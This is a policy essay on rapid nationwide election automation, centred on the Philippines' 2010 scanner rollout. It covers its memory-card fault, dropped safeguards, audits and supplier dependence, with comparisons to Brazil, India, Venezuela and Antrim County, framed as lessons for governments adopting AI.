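# Lessons from rapid nationwide election automation for governments adopting AI

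## How automated elections work and how they are checked

An automated election system consists of the machines, software and networks that an election authority uses to record, count, transmit or add up votes. The Philippines, Brazil, India and Venezuela all moved their national elections from hand counting to such systems between the 1990s and 2010, at very different speeds and with different kinds of suppliers. The usual reasons were slow counts and fraud. Goldsmith and Ruthrauff write in *Case Study Report on the Philippines 2010 Elections* that counting at a Philippine polling station could take 18 hours, that adding up the results could take as long as 40 days, and that the wait raised the risk of violence.

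Governments that put AI systems into core state functions face a decision similar to election automation. An AI system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. A core state function is a task that only the state performs with binding effect, such as taxation, benefits, policing or elections themselves. In both cases, somebody tends to set the launch date before anyone knows whether the system will be ready, and an outside supplier often understands the system better than the officials who buy it. The public also cannot see how the system produces its results. A party agent at a hand count can watch officials unfold each ballot, but nobody can watch a memory chip add votes or a language model process a benefit claim.

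Ballot secrecy also makes elections harder to check. A bank customer who finds a wrong transaction on a statement can ask the bank to correct it. *Testing, Source Code Review and Certification* (2013), a guide from the US-based National Democratic Institute, explains that voters cannot do the same because a secret ballot leaves no statement with the voter's name on it. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) describes two extremes. Signed ballots would let anyone verify the count but reveal how each person voted, while a sealed black box would keep votes secret but prevent anyone from verifying the outcome.

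### A vote on paper, counted by a scanner

An optical-scan counter reads paper ballots that voters have marked by hand. The Philippines chose this type for its 2010 elections. Preparation starts well before polling day with a file called the election definition, which links each oval on the ballot to a candidate. Staff copy it to a memory card for each scanner. On polling day, poll workers first print a report showing zero votes for every candidate. Each voter then shades the ovals and feeds the ballot into the scanner. The scanner checks printed marks along the edge to confirm that the ballot belongs to that polling station, and it returns ballots with ambiguous marks so that voters can try again (Philippine voters had a total of four attempts). When the scanner accepts a ballot, it saves an image of it and its reading of the votes to the memory card, and the paper drops into a locked box.

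A mistake in the ballot definition can assign votes to the wrong candidate, and a scanner can misread a faint mark. Anyone able to tamper with the memory card or the scanner's software could also shift votes deliberately at this stage. The voter would be unlikely to notice. Philippine voters saw a message confirming that the machine had accepted the ballot, but it didn't show how the machine had read the ovals, and observer groups objected to this omission. The ballots in the box, with the voters' own marks, remain as evidence.

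When voting closes, the scanner prints a tally sheet, called a poll tape in the United States, with the votes for each candidate. Party watchers and observers who obtain a copy can use it to detect changes made after the figures leave the polling place. The copy does not help them detect errors in how the scanner read the ballots, because it shows only what the scanner counted.

The scanner next sends its figures over a mobile or satellite link, or staff carry the memory card by hand if the link fails. Files can go missing, or an attacker can substitute a false one. The standard defence against false files is a digital signature, a code that ties a file to the machine or official that sent it. Finally, computers at municipal, provincial and national level add up the figures. An error at this stage can distort thousands of votes at once, but it is also the easiest kind for outsiders to find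 if the authority publishes the result of every polling station. A newspaper or a losing party can then compare the published results with its tally sheets and redo the sum.

In November 2020, Antrim County, Michigan, published incorrect election results because of an error in adding up the votes. The first results gave Joe Biden 7,769 votes and Donald Trump 4,509; the final figures were 5,960 and 9,748. Halderman investigated the error at the request of state officials and explained it in *The Antrim County 2020 Election Incident* (2022). In October, the county had corrected three ballot designs and loaded a new election definition onto its central computer, but it updated the memory cards of only two of its 18 scanners before polling day. The scanners recorded which ovals voters had marked, but the central computer interpreted much of that data using a definition that no longer matched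 the scanners'. Halderman found no security breach. The corrected totals agreed with the poll tapes, and a hand count of the paper ballots confirmed the presidential result.

### A vote without a ballot

On a direct-recording machine, the voter presses a button or touches a screen, and the machine stores the vote electronically. Brazil and India built their systems around this type, and Venezuela adopted it in 2004 and added a printed slip. In Brazil and Venezuela, the machine prints a tally sheet when voting closes. In India, staff carry the sealed machines to a counting centre and read out the totals.

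Storage is the step that differs most from scanning. Rivest and Wack (2006) point out in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* that a paperless machine produces only one set of vote records, so officials have nothing independent to compare it with. A programmer who forgets to set a variable to zero could corrupt that set by accident, and an insider could do it on purpose, while the screen still showed the voter the right name. Storage also has to protect secrecy. If the machine keeps votes in the order they were cast, a poll worker with a list of arrivals can work out who voted for whom. For this reason, European Union Election Observation's *Practical Core Team Guidelines for Observing the Use of ICTs in Elections* (2025) call for the records to be in random order.

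Some failures are at least visible. Rivest and Wack cite a voting system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. It lost about 4,400 votes, and officials had to re-run part of the election. Poll workers can spot such a loss by comparing the number of votes with the number of people who signed in, but they cannot get the votes back.

### Four kinds of check

**Testing before use.** An election authority runs acceptance tests on a new system to see whether it meets the specification, including under heavy load and attack. Before each election, staff should test every machine with ballots whose contents they know. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that certifies voting systems, advises in *Logic & Accuracy Testing* that the test ballots include every choice at least once, along with blank ballots and ballots with too many marks. A pass shows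 that the machine counted those ballots correctly on that day. In the Philippines in 2010, a test exposed a configuration fault days before the vote.

These tests miss a lot. A few hundred test votes would not reveal that a machine's memory fills up at 3,000. Rivest and Wack also note that some systems ran the test on different software from the election itself, and malicious code could in principle stay dormant until polling day. Antrim's townships tested their scanners in late October, but the EAC's checklist also has testers upload the results to the central system and print a report from it, which would probably have exposed the county's mismatch.

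**Source-code review.** Source code is the human-readable form of the program that the machines run. Reviewers check it for errors, security holes and anything planted. They can find faults but cannot prove that none remain. Rivest and Wack consider finding every error in a large system impossible, or else extremely expensive. The terms of access matter almost as much as the reviewers' skill. NDI recommends that party and civil-society experts be free to publish what they find, without non-disclosure agreements, and prefers fully open code. Open code is now a practical option. In September 2026, VotingWorks, a US non-profit, announced the first federal certification of an open-source voting system (VotingWorks, 2026).

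**Hash comparison.** Reviewers read source code, but machines run a translated version of it, so somebody has to show that the two correspond. The EAC's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* describes a process in which an independent laboratory does the translation itself. The laboratory wipes a computer, loads the reviewed code and confirms that nothing has changed since the review. It then produces the program that the machines will run and computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Officials can later compute hashes from the installed software and compare them with the laboratory's list.

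A matching hash shows that the machine holds the approved version, but not that this version counts correctly, and Rivest and Wack complain that people confuse the two. If the machine computes its own hash, tampered software can display the expected code, so the comparison needs a tool from outside the machine. Officials must also repeat the check after any late correction.

**Hand counts of paper.** After the vote, people count some or all of the paper ballots and compare their figures with the machine's. Of the four checks, only this one tests the election result itself, and nobody has to understand the software to do it. The paper must be genuine, so someone has to guard the boxes from polling day until the count. A hand count also checks only the contests that people count. Antrim hand-counted its presidential race, but Halderman later found a one-vote error in another contest that may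 have reversed a village vote on licensing a marijuana shop.

On a direct-recording machine, a printer produces the paper record, which India calls a VVPAT (voter-verifiable paper audit trail). The voter is supposed to read it before it drops into the box, but *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) cites considerable evidence that voters rarely look and are unlikely to notice an altered vote. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter misses it, the hand count will agree with the machine and both will be wrong. Ballots that voters mark by hand do not have this problem.

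### Software independence

Suppose 300 people vote at a polling station, 155 for candidate A and 145 for candidate B, but a software fault records ten of A's votes for B. The machine then reports 145 for A and 155 for B. The total still matches the number of signatures in the voter list, and the tally sheet, the transmitted file and the national sum all agree with one another. Counting the ballots by hand will reveal the error if voters marked them on paper, but if the votes exist only in the machine's memory, a recount will reproduce the same wrong numbers.

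These two cases differ in what Rivest and Wack call *software independence*. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed software error cannot cause a wrong result that nobody could detect. Their stronger standard also requires that officials can correct the error without holding the election again. Whether a machine with a paper trail meets this standard is partly a legal question. If the law lets the paper serve as the official ballot, officials can use it to correct the result. If the paper is only evidence of an error, the election may have to be held again. US federal guidelines adopted the basic principle in 2021 and extended it to hardware faults.

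Jamroga and colleagues turned the definition into mathematics, and the exercise exposed something the verbal version leaves vague. Write $P[S]$ for the whole voting system running correct software $S$, $P[S']$ for the same system after a change to the software, $v$ for the votes, and $a$ for an audit that returns $F$ (false) when it finds the result wrong. In the stricter of their first two formulations, the following must hold for every altered version $S'$:

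$$\forall E' \in exec(P[S'],v):\ \big(\exists E \in exec(P[S],v):\ result(E)=result(E')\big)\ \lor\ a(E')=F$$

The formula means that every run of the altered system either gives a result that the correct software could have given or fails the audit $a$. Because the audit is part of the formula, a machine is software-independent only in combination with a check that the law permits and the authority can afford. The paper also requires that an audit raise an alarm only when something is wrong, since the original wording, taken literally, would accept a check that rejected every election. It distinguishes a *verifiable* system from a *verified* election, because a country can print a paper record of every vote and count none of them.

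Elections can also be checked without paper. In cryptographic schemes such as those Keeler and Smyth explain, each voter's encrypted ballot goes onto a public list. Officials can combine the encrypted ballots, decrypt only the total, and publish a proof that anyone can check. Jamroga and colleagues describe such systems as piloted but not yet widely adopted in political elections. Most voters would have to take the mathematics on trust, so *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a voter's check should remain sound even if all the software used in checking is malicious.

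### "Rapid", "untested" and the four rollouts

NDI estimates that certification alone takes six to 12 months, and each correction may require the authority to repeat all the tests. A rollout is *rapid* when the time between the contract and the first binding nationwide vote is too short for the system to fail its tests, be repaired and be tested again, which in practice means about a year or less. A system is *untested* when nobody has tried it under the conditions of real use, with ordinary voters, briefly trained poll workers, patchy mobile signal and a fixed election date. A system can be untested in this sense even if it has passed a laboratory or acceptance test, as most of the systems in the four countries had.

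| Country and election authority | Machine | Earlier use in real elections | Nationwide use | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Superior Electoral Court (TSE) | Direct-recording | 1996, larger cities | 2000 | State design, private manufacturers |
| India, Election Commission (ECI) | Direct-recording | 1982, part of one constituency in Kerala | 2004; paper trail at all polling stations in 2019 | Two state-owned companies |
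| Venezuela, National Electoral Council (CNE) | Direct-recording with paper trail | None for this machine; scanners from 1998 | August 2004, for most voters | Consortium led by Smartmatic, a private company |
| Philippines, Commission on Elections (COMELEC) | Optical-scan counter | Regional pilots in 1996 and 2008 | May 2010 | Smartmatic with a local partner |

India took 22 years to get from its first trial to a general election held entirely on machines, and Brazil took four. Venezuela had about six months between signing its contract and the 2004 recall referendum. The Philippines had about ten months between contract and election, with some 50 million registered voters spread over roughly 2,000 inhabited islands.

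## The Philippines in 2010: a nationwide rollout in under a year

Before 2010, Filipino voters wrote their candidates' names on the ballot by hand. Poll workers read the names aloud, interpreted unclear ones and sent the totals up through municipal and provincial boards. National results took about a month. The Carter Center, a US non-profit that observes elections and sent a small technical mission in 2010, concluded that the slow count fed fears of corruption. Those fears grew after the 2004 presidential election. In June 2005, recordings surfaced of phone calls made during the count, in which President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo appeared to discuss her lead with an election commissioner. She apologised on television for speaking to an election official but denied cheating. A machine count that reached Manila overnight would leave much less time for anyone to change the totals.

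### A voided contract, a missed trial and a regional pilot

Congress authorised nationwide automation in 1997, and COMELEC tried to buy machines for the 2004 election. It awarded Mega Pacific Consortium a 1.249 billion peso contract for 1,991 counting machines. A COMELEC insider admitted that the commission had rushed the award after its budget came late, according to the Philippine Star's *Comelec blames budget for automation failure* (2004). On 13 January 2004, four months before the vote, the Supreme Court voided the contract and condemned the commission's "illegal, imprudent and hasty actions". It found no agreement binding the consortium's supposed partners to one another. The country voted by hand, and the court noted in a later ruling that COMELEC had kept paying while the case was pending.

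Congress tried again in January 2007 with a law that phased in automation. In the first election after the law took effect, COMELEC had to use an automated system in at least two large cities and two provinces in each of the three main island groups. After that, it had to use one nationwide. That first election came in May 2007, less than four months later, and COMELEC used no machines because it lacked the time and money.

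COMELEC finally held a pilot in August 2008, in the regional elections of Muslim Mindanao, a southern region with a long-running armed conflict. It tested two systems there and used neither in 2010. Voters in Maguindanao province used direct-recording machines, while voters in the other provinces marked paper ballots, which staff gathered and scanned at each voting centre. In 2010, every polling station would have its own scanner and voters would feed in their own ballots. Still, COMELEC and several senators considered the regional vote a success, and it became the main argument for automating the whole country in 2010.

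### Ten months from contract to vote

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | COMELEC decides on full automation and invites bids; Congress approves 11.3 billion pesos |
| 27–30 May 2009 | Smartmatic's demonstration machines pass a 26-point test |
| 10 July 2009 | COMELEC signs the contract, a day after opponents sue |
| 10 September 2009 | The Supreme Court dismisses the suit |
| Late January 2010 | COMELEC and Smartmatic hold field tests |
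| 4 February 2010 | Technicians build the final program from the source code |
| 25 February 2010 | Parties and civil-society groups may start to view the source code |
| 9 March 2010 | COMELEC's technical committee certifies the system |
| 3 May 2010 | Final testing begins and exposes the memory-card fault |
| 10 May 2010 | The country votes |

The contract covered the lease of 82,200 scanners, with software, transmission equipment and project management, for 7.2 billion pesos. It nearly fell through. On 29 June, COMELEC's chairman announced that Smartmatic's local partner, Total Information Management, was pulling out, and the two companies reconciled only on 3 July, as the Philippine news organisation VERA Files reported in *SC asked to stop automated poll contract signing*. The supply chain also included Dominion Voting Systems, a Canadian company that owned the scanner software and kept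 the sole right to change it, and a Taiwanese manufacturer that built the scanners in China.

The lawsuit delayed manufacture and delivery, and later steps also slipped. Congress had required the technical committee to certify the system at least three months before the election, but the committee did so only two months before. The Carter Center attributed much of the time pressure to the legal challenges and advised COMELEC to allow time for them in future elections. That advice seems fair, since a government that buys voting machines after a voided contract should expect a lawsuit.

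### Did the law require a trial first?

Lawyer Harry Roque and nine other citizens asked the Supreme Court to cancel the contract. They argued that Congress had required a limited trial before a nationwide rollout, and that COMELEC had never held one.

Justice Presbitero Velasco (2009), writing for the majority in *Roque v. Commission on Elections*, rejected the argument. He conceded that a trial in a real election would have been "the ideal norm", but he read the clause about cities and provinces as applying only to May 2007. Otherwise, he reasoned, one missed trial would bar automation for good. For 2010, Congress required only that the chosen system had worked in an earlier election "here or abroad". COMELEC had found that scanners of this type had worked in Ontario and New York, though Smartmatic had not necessarily supplied them. Velasco added that Congress knew there had been no trial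 in 2007 when it approved the money in March 2009, and that the regional vote of 2008 was similar enough to count as one.

Justice Antonio Carpio, in his *Dissenting Opinion* (2009), read the law as requiring automation in two phases. He quoted the Senate debate, in which the bill's sponsor, Richard Gordon, said he wanted a pilot so that the country would be ready to "go all out" by 2010. The majority quoted Gordon too, because he had since said that the 2008 vote was test enough. Carpio argued that a demonstration shows only that the scanners work, not that the phone networks, servers, technicians, poll workers and voters will work together. The country's telecommunications coverage was then no more than 75%. Field tests and mock elections could not reproduce election day either. He would have limited the machines to the selected cities and provinces in 2010 and gone nationwide in 2013.

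Three of the 14 justices who took part dissented, and one of them, Arturo Brion, did not think the law required a pilot. The majority's reading of the law is at least as natural as Carpio's, but his view of the engineering was closer to what happened. Senator Francis Escudero, who co-chaired the congressional committee that oversaw automation, had objected that success abroad proved little because the supplier was using this customised version for the first time, according to a press release from the Senate of the Philippines (2009). In May 2010, the scanners mostly worked, but there were errors in a set of files written for Philippine ballots, which no election in Ontario or New York could have tested. A pilot in 2007 would not have caught those errors, since they were made while the 2010 ballots were at the printer, but it would have given COMELEC one rehearsal of producing ballots and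 memory cards together.

### Ten test ballots and 76,000 memory cards

All the scanners ran the same program, and the election definition on the memory card adapted each one to its polling station. The Center for People Empowerment in Governance (CenPEG), a Philippine policy group, became the system's most persistent critic. *Problem of the CF Cards*, by CenPEG computer scientist Pablo Manalastas, explains how card and ballot must match. Suppose the oval for a candidate named Acosta is at position (70, 260) on the scanned page and the oval for Aquino is just below, at (70, 290). If the card lists Aquino at (70, 260), the scanner will give Acosta's votes to Aquino. If the card is only a few pixels off, the result depends on how much of the expected oval the voter's shading still covers.

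The ballot had national contests on the front and local contests on the back. During printing, the spacing on the back changed from single to double, but nobody updated the cards. The scanners therefore checked the wrong rows for ovals on the back, skipping some candidates and crediting votes to others. Cesar Flores, Smartmatic's spokesman, called this a human error. He also said that two scanners had malfunctioned in April, when overseas voting opened in Hong Kong, but that nobody discovered the problem until 3 May.

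On that day, a Monday, poll workers began the final test that COMELEC required at every polling station. They fed ten marked ballots into the scanner, printed the result and compared it with their own count of the same ballots. The local totals did not match. *Voting machines fail* (Ubac, Quismundo and Alave, 2010), in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*, reported that 95% of some 700 machines in Pampanga and Bataan provinces failed to count votes for local candidates. Officials insisted that the scanners had read the national contests correctly, but the Nacionalista Party disputed this. It showed reporters a tally sheet from another province and said that the machine had given ten test votes for two opposition presidential candidates to the administration's candidate. The party's spokesman asked whether this was "automated cheating".

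COMELEC recalled all 76,000 cards on 4 May. It could not reprint 50 million ballots within a week, so it had to change the cards to match the ballots. According to the Carter Center, Smartmatic used 18,000 spare cards, bought another 30,000 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and rewrote thousands that came back from the provinces. Private companies lent helicopters and planes to deliver the cards, as Tech Wire Asia reported in *Philippines vote machines work after rushed repair*. Most polling stations ran or repeated the ten-ballot test on 8 and 9 May, and a few did so on election morning. NDI's *Implementing E-Counting* (2013) cites observer groups and COMELEC officials who said that some stations never did.

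The Carter Center received no report of an uncorrected card in use on polling day. Manalastas objected that COMELEC never published how many stations had received a new card and passed the test before the polls opened, the only figure that could have settled whether any uncorrected cards were used.

As in Antrim County ten years later, the ballots did not match the election definition. In the Philippines, a simple test caught the fault before anyone voted, because poll workers compared the machine's figures with their own. The timing was also lucky, because COMELEC's rules allowed the test as late as three days before the election, and finding the fault on 7 May would have left almost no time to replace the cards.

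### Why nine months of testing missed it

For the formal certification, SysTest Labs, a US testing company, examined the source code and found no instructions written to produce a false count. Smartmatic then corrected the faults that SysTest had classed as critical or major. But the review excluded the software that generated the ballots, and no source code review could have revealed a mismatch with ballots that were not yet final.

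Smartmatic also ran acceptance tests in China, on arrival in the Philippines and again after it had configured the machines. Two government agencies took some part in these tests. Flores said that the ballots in the warehouse tests had a different layout from the real ones. The ballots in the mock elections also had a different layout. The Carter Center found that COMELEC held more mock elections than the law required, but in all except one no more than 100 people voted, and nobody counted the ballots by hand to check the machine's result. A scanner could therefore have miscounted in a mock election without anyone noticing.

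Flores, the supplier's spokesman, blamed COMELEC for refusing to use real ballots in the tests. He had an interest in shifting the blame, but the commission could in fact print no more than 50.7 million ballots, one for each registered voter. To prevent ballot stuffing, Congress had replaced a rule that gave each polling station 20% more ballots than voters with one that allowed just three spares. The new rule discouraged realistic testing but may not have ruled it out. The ten ballots used in the May tests carried a special mark to distinguish them from live ones, and COMELEC could presumably have printed such ballots for earlier tests as well.

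Poor project management added to the problems. COMELEC's project office consisted of department heads who knew manual elections but had never run an automated one. NDI found that the office held no regular meetings, had no formal reporting, and moved its deadlines as it missed them. It spent most of its time troubleshooting and had little left for quality control. The cost of the election rose from a budgeted 11.3 billion pesos to 16.5 billion.

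### Safeguards that fell away

When the Supreme Court let the project go ahead in September 2009, Velasco pointed to several protections. The scanner had a screen that could show voters how it had read their ballots, and parties and candidates could review the source code. He contrasted this with Florida in 2000, where the manufacturer had allegedly kept its code secret. By polling day, the screen no longer showed voters their choices, and hardly anyone outside the project had examined the code.

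COMELEC had the screen display switched off because it feared that the extra step would slow the queue and that voters would photograph the screen to prove to vote buyers how they had voted. These were real concerns, but the Carter Center judged that the decision directly breached the election law, which required a way for voters to check that the machine had registered their choices.

COMELEC opened the source code to reviewers on 25 February 2010, three weeks after technicians had built the final program from it. Reviewers could read it only on COMELEC's premises. Many watchdog groups declined because they thought an inadequate review that found nothing would look like an endorsement. CenPEG went to court for better access and won, but only after the election. COMELEC offered the code for review on 9 May 2013, four days before the next national vote, according to NDI's *Nonpartisan Citizen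 Oversight of Elections in the Philippines*.

The rush led COMELEC to drop the automated ultraviolet check on ballots. Every ballot carried a mark in ultraviolet ink, and the scanners were supposed to reject any ballot without it, but they turned out to be unable to read the mark. Carter Center observers heard several explanations, including that hurried printing had misaligned the mark and that the ink was too thin. COMELEC did not want to stop printing, so it disabled the check and bought a handheld ultraviolet lamp for each polling station. The observers saw lamps in use in only a handful of stations, and in one, officials had left the lamp in its packaging because someone had told them it was expensive.

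COMELEC also gave up the tender's plan for poll workers to sign the results file digitally before transmission, using keys issued by an independent body. Instead, Smartmatic generated the keys, each scanner applied its own signature, and poll workers had instructions to answer "no" when the machine prompted them to sign. COMELEC did not cite lack of time. It worried that one absent poll worker could block a transmission, and it said that the country lacked the legal framework for digital signatures. Professional IT groups replied that a Philippine company had issued digital signature certificates for the 2008 pilot. The change left the supplier in control of the keys meant to prove where the results came from.

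Plastic seals on the memory-card slots were the simplest protection against tampering. The new cards arrived late, which left poll workers unsure whether to reseal the slots, and the seals were sometimes missing or of the wrong type. On election day, most of the slots that Carter Center observers saw had no seal. The observers neither saw nor heard of any tampering, but an unsealed slot makes tampering harder to rule out afterwards.

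### Polling day

The wait for results fell from a month to two or three days. Within five hours of the close of voting, 57% of polling stations had sent their results to COMELEC's servers, and 78.5% had done so by the next morning. By midnight on 12 May, 92% of the stations that used a wireless link had reported. The Carter Center took these numbers from the Twitter accounts of Flores and an election commissioner and could not get them confirmed, but the speed of transmission is not in dispute. On 13 May, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ 2010) reported that less than 4% of the vote, or about 1.5 million votes, was still outstanding.

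The canvassing software was less flexible than the old boards. COMELEC had configured it to declare winners and pass totals upwards only after every polling station had reported. A few stations in many districts could not transmit, so the commission had to change the rule to let boards proceed if the missing votes could not alter the outcome.

Smartmatic said that it replaced fewer than 400 of the scanners, about one in 200, and had some 6,000 spares. *Glitches Mar Historic Elections in the Philippines* (Santos, 2010) reported jammed ballots, faulty memory cards, power cuts, and breakdowns that forced some poll workers to count by hand. The Carter Center looked for cases of hand counting and found none. In a survey cited by NDI, nearly 40% of the teams of poll workers had trouble operating the machines, most often with paper jams during printing, though few of the problems were severe.

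Voters complained mostly about the queues. The budget covered only about 80,000 scanners, so COMELEC merged roughly 320,000 polling stations into 76,347. A station that used to serve some 200 voters now served up to 1,000, with no more staff than before. Many people waited over three hours, and 71% of respondents in one poll reported very long lines. COMELEC extended voting by an hour. The lines formed at the desk where officials checked names, and many classrooms had empty seats while people queued outside. The scanners were not the bottleneck, because a voter needed only about 20 seconds to feed in a ballot, so one machine could take 1,000 ballots in less than six hours.

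Ballot secrecy also suffered. Congress had dropped the requirement for voting booths, and many voters did not use the cardboard folders they were given to hide their ballots. If the scanner returned a ballot, poll workers often looked through it to find the problem. There were no spare ballots, so officials commonly told voters with an ambiguous mark to fill in the doubtful oval completely. This meant voting for someone they had not chosen, or losing their vote in that contest so that the rest of the ballot would count.

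Public confidence nevertheless rose. NDI reports that trust in COMELEC was about 30 percentage points higher after the election than before it, and credits the commission's policy of publicly answering any problem or criticism within three hours. Congress held hearings on the system while tallying the presidential vote, and a House committee held separate hearings. Neither produced solid proof of fraud, and a lawyers' group that monitored the vote reported seeing none. The Carter Center found nothing to suggest that anyone had compromised the overall result. Benigno Aquino III won the presidency, and the national results closely matched pre-election polls.

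### The random manual audit

The 2007 law called for a hand count of the paper ballots in at least one polling station per congressional district. After criticism of the small sample, COMELEC raised the number to five on 30 April, ten days before the vote. With 229 districts, this came to 1,145 stations, or 1.5% of the total. COMELEC left 350 neighbourhoods out of the draw because they were too hard to reach. Teams would count the votes for president, vice-president, Congress, governor and mayor. Neither the audit nor its results could delay the declaration of winners.

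The plan was sound. Officials would draw numbered balls to select the stations at noon on election day, after voting had begun, so nobody could know in advance where cheating would be safe. Fresh teams would take custody of the ballot boxes as soon as the polls closed and count the ballots in front of party representatives. The draw was late, and the Carter Center heard that officials had not followed the procedure. Nobody kept official minutes. The teams learned of their assignments only after the boxes had left for the municipal treasurers' offices. In many cases, the treasurers were reluctant to give them access to the ballots because nobody had told them of the change. COMELEC blamed a broken fax machine for the failure to notify the treasurers.

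Some audit teams were still counting two days after the election. On 11 June, a month after the vote, COMELEC reported 1,092 completed audits and 53 unfinished ones. Parties and observer groups could not find out the times and places of the counts early enough to send watchers. The delay made the audits less open to the public and weaker as evidence, since counting ballots that have been moved and stored in an office proves less than counting them in the polling station.

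The counts that teams finished were reassuring. The Parish Pastoral Council for Responsible Voting (PPCRV), a church-based group and COMELEC's official citizens' partner, described the differences across the first 1,063 audits as minimal. Hand and machine counts matched exactly in 80% of the tallies, and only 14 stations had double-digit differences. The largest gap was 99 votes, between 352 on the machine's tally sheet and 253 on the audit form, which looks like a copying error. Ten of the 1,092 completed audits required further investigation. One problem COMELEC investigated was an ink mark on a scanner's sensor, which had made the machine detect too many votes in a local contest.

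COMELEC did not publish the audit results, and the Carter Center relied on interviews. For security reasons, COMELEC twice refused to let the Center's observers watch officials compare the audit forms with the tally sheets. The observers were allowed in on the third attempt. Most of the differences they saw were of fewer than five votes, but one form had unexplained gaps of up to 94 votes in the races for mayor and governor.

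PPCRV ran a second check on the transmission of results. Volunteers typed in the figures from the printed tally sheets and compared them with the data that had reached the group's own server. By 18 May, they had entered about 50,000 of the 76,347 sheets and found 29 discrepancies. In 23, poll workers had apparently sent the results of the ten-ballot test in place of the real ones, or had kept a printout of the test. Nobody explained the other six to the observers. The comparison is strong evidence against large-scale tampering between polling station and server, but not against misread ballots.

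### What the critics found

CenPEG was much more critical. The European Union funded its study, Project 30-30, which was named after the 30 weaknesses and 30 remedies CenPEG had listed before the vote. The study drew on case studies in nine provincial areas and on thousands of volunteers in at least 50 provinces. According to VERA Files' *Study questions credibility of May 10 polls*, CenPEG concluded that missing safeguards had damaged the accuracy, security and reliability of the results. Among other problems, it reported that scanners across the country had stamped results with the wrong date or time. The Carter Center had also noticed the wrong dates, but said they affected a small number of machines and no votes.

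Other reports support parts of CenPEG's case. VERA Files' *Automation failure casts doubt on poll results in Nueva Ecija* reports that up to 98% of the scanners in the town of Guimba did not transmit their results. VERA Files' *Don't buy PCOS from Smartmatic, Comelec urged* reports that a member of COMELEC's advisory council said more than 1,000 memory cards had become scrambled during power cuts because poll workers had not connected the backup batteries. COMELEC also stopped posting results by polling station once about 90% were online, and then took the data down. IT experts who had copied the website found anomalies and gaps in it, and NDI notes that the commission never explained the errors or the removal.

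Neither side's evidence is complete. The Carter Center had ten observers on polling day, in Metro Manila and two other cities, and none in remote areas or in Muslim Mindanao. CenPEG covered far more ground, but it had campaigned against the system and was suing COMELEC at the time. The Center's conclusion holds up well for the presidency, because the result agreed with the polls and with hand counts in over 1,000 stations. Local results are less certain, because the memory-card fault had affected the local side of the ballot and a few dozen votes can decide a small town's race. The audit skipped vice-mayors and councillors and checked most towns' mayoral races in few stations or none. The absence of proven fraud is therefore weak evidence that every local count was right.

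The election also left COMELEC dependent on its supplier. Smartmatic said it had deployed more than 48,000 technicians, and most poll workers relied on them entirely when a machine had problems. Regional election directors needed the company's approval to obtain spare scanners and batteries. PCIJ reported that the company had committed to stay only until 15 May, and that on 13 May the watchdog group Halalang Marangal was asking it not to leave because the vice-presidential race was still undecided. COMELEC later bought the leased machines and chose Smartmatic again to supply memory cards for the 2013 election. The head of its bids committee said the committee had looked only at the sample cards (Mikha Flores, 2013, *2010 glitches not considered in awarding Smartmatic flash card contract*).

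## The Philippines since 2010: one supplier, then a replacement

The 2009 contract gave COMELEC an option to buy the leased scanners for a further 2.13 billion pesos if it notified Smartmatic by 31 December 2010. COMELEC missed the deadline but used the option anyway. Its relationship with Smartmatic, which began with a lease for one election, lasted more than a decade.

### Buying the leased machines

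In September 2010, COMELEC bought 920 scanners for special elections in three provinces and put off a decision on the other 81,280. Two weeks before the deadline for that decision, Cesar Flores, who by then chaired Smartmatic's Philippine venture, offered COMELEC three more months to decide, with free storage and maintenance. COMELEC let both deadlines pass. Smartmatic kept extending the offer, the last time until 31 March 2012.

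By then, COMELEC's own technology advisers had told it not to buy. In a February 2012 resolution quoted by GMA News, the COMELEC Advisory Council concluded that the commission "would be better off not exercising the option" and could then look for a better system for 2013. The people who later sued said the council had also warned that a purchase tying COMELEC to one vendor for the rest of the system would shut out other bidders and might erode public trust.

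COMELEC signed on 30 March 2012, a day before the last extension ran out. It agreed to pay 1.83 billion pesos, about a quarter of the original contract price, and argued that this was prudent given its funds. A competitor would have struggled to match the price, since COMELEC had already paid Smartmatic to use the same machines.

Opponents filed four petitions. They argued that the option had lapsed, so the sale was a new purchase that required public bidding, and that the extensions gave Smartmatic a benefit its rivals in 2009 never had. They also pointed out that COMELEC had managed a full tender with only ten months left before the 2010 election. In *Capalla v. Commission on Elections*, Justice Diosdado Peralta (2012) rejected these arguments. He reasoned that the parties could extend the option while the contract was in force, because the contract allowed amendments and did not forbid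 an extension. It remained in force until COMELEC released the performance security, a guarantee that Smartmatic had posted. The *Philippine Daily Inquirer* reported the 11–3 vote in *Supreme Court upholds Comelec on PCOS deal* and the court's later, final confirmation of the ruling in *SC affirms Comelec purchase of PCOS machines*.

Peralta's reading is defensible as contract law, but it gives the incumbent supplier a strong position. The supplier can keep its offer open for as long as the old contract formally lasts, and the authority can accept it without seeking other bids.

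COMELEC hoped that owning the machines would make it more independent. Justice Roberto Abad noted in his own Supreme Court opinion that the commission meant to run the 2013 election directly with the purchased machines, and that the advisory council had urged it to ensure it had full control. But the scanners still needed memory cards and software that COMELEC did not make.

### Cards that fit the machines

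COMELEC had promised to put everything else for 2013 out to public bidding, and it tried twice to do so for the memory cards. The journalist Mikha Flores reported that the first tender failed because the only bidder, LDLA Marketing, was ineligible, and the second because COMELEC disqualified LDLA and another company. The law then allowed COMELEC to negotiate directly with suppliers.

Three companies submitted sample cards, and COMELEC's technical staff tried them in the scanners. The cards from Smartmatic's two rivals were hard to remove, and the head of the bids committee said a poll worker would need "tweezers or something". Smartmatic had first asked for 50.96 million pesos, more than the approved budget of 46.58 million. Procurement law requires agencies to reject such bids, but Smartmatic was able to cut its price to 45.21 million in the negotiation, and it won the contract in December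 2012.

The sum was tiny compared with the price of the scanners. But any rival's card had to fit a slot in a machine Smartmatic had supplied, so the 2009 tender partly decided the 2012 one. Smartmatic, whose cards had nearly caused the 2010 election to fail, sold COMELEC the replacements.

### A quarrel over Puerto Rico

Dominion owned the scanner software and had licensed it to Smartmatic in October 2009. Smartmatic had signed its Philippine contract three months earlier, relying on previous agreements between the two companies. The licence covered the whole world except the United States and Canada, where Dominion wanted to do business itself.

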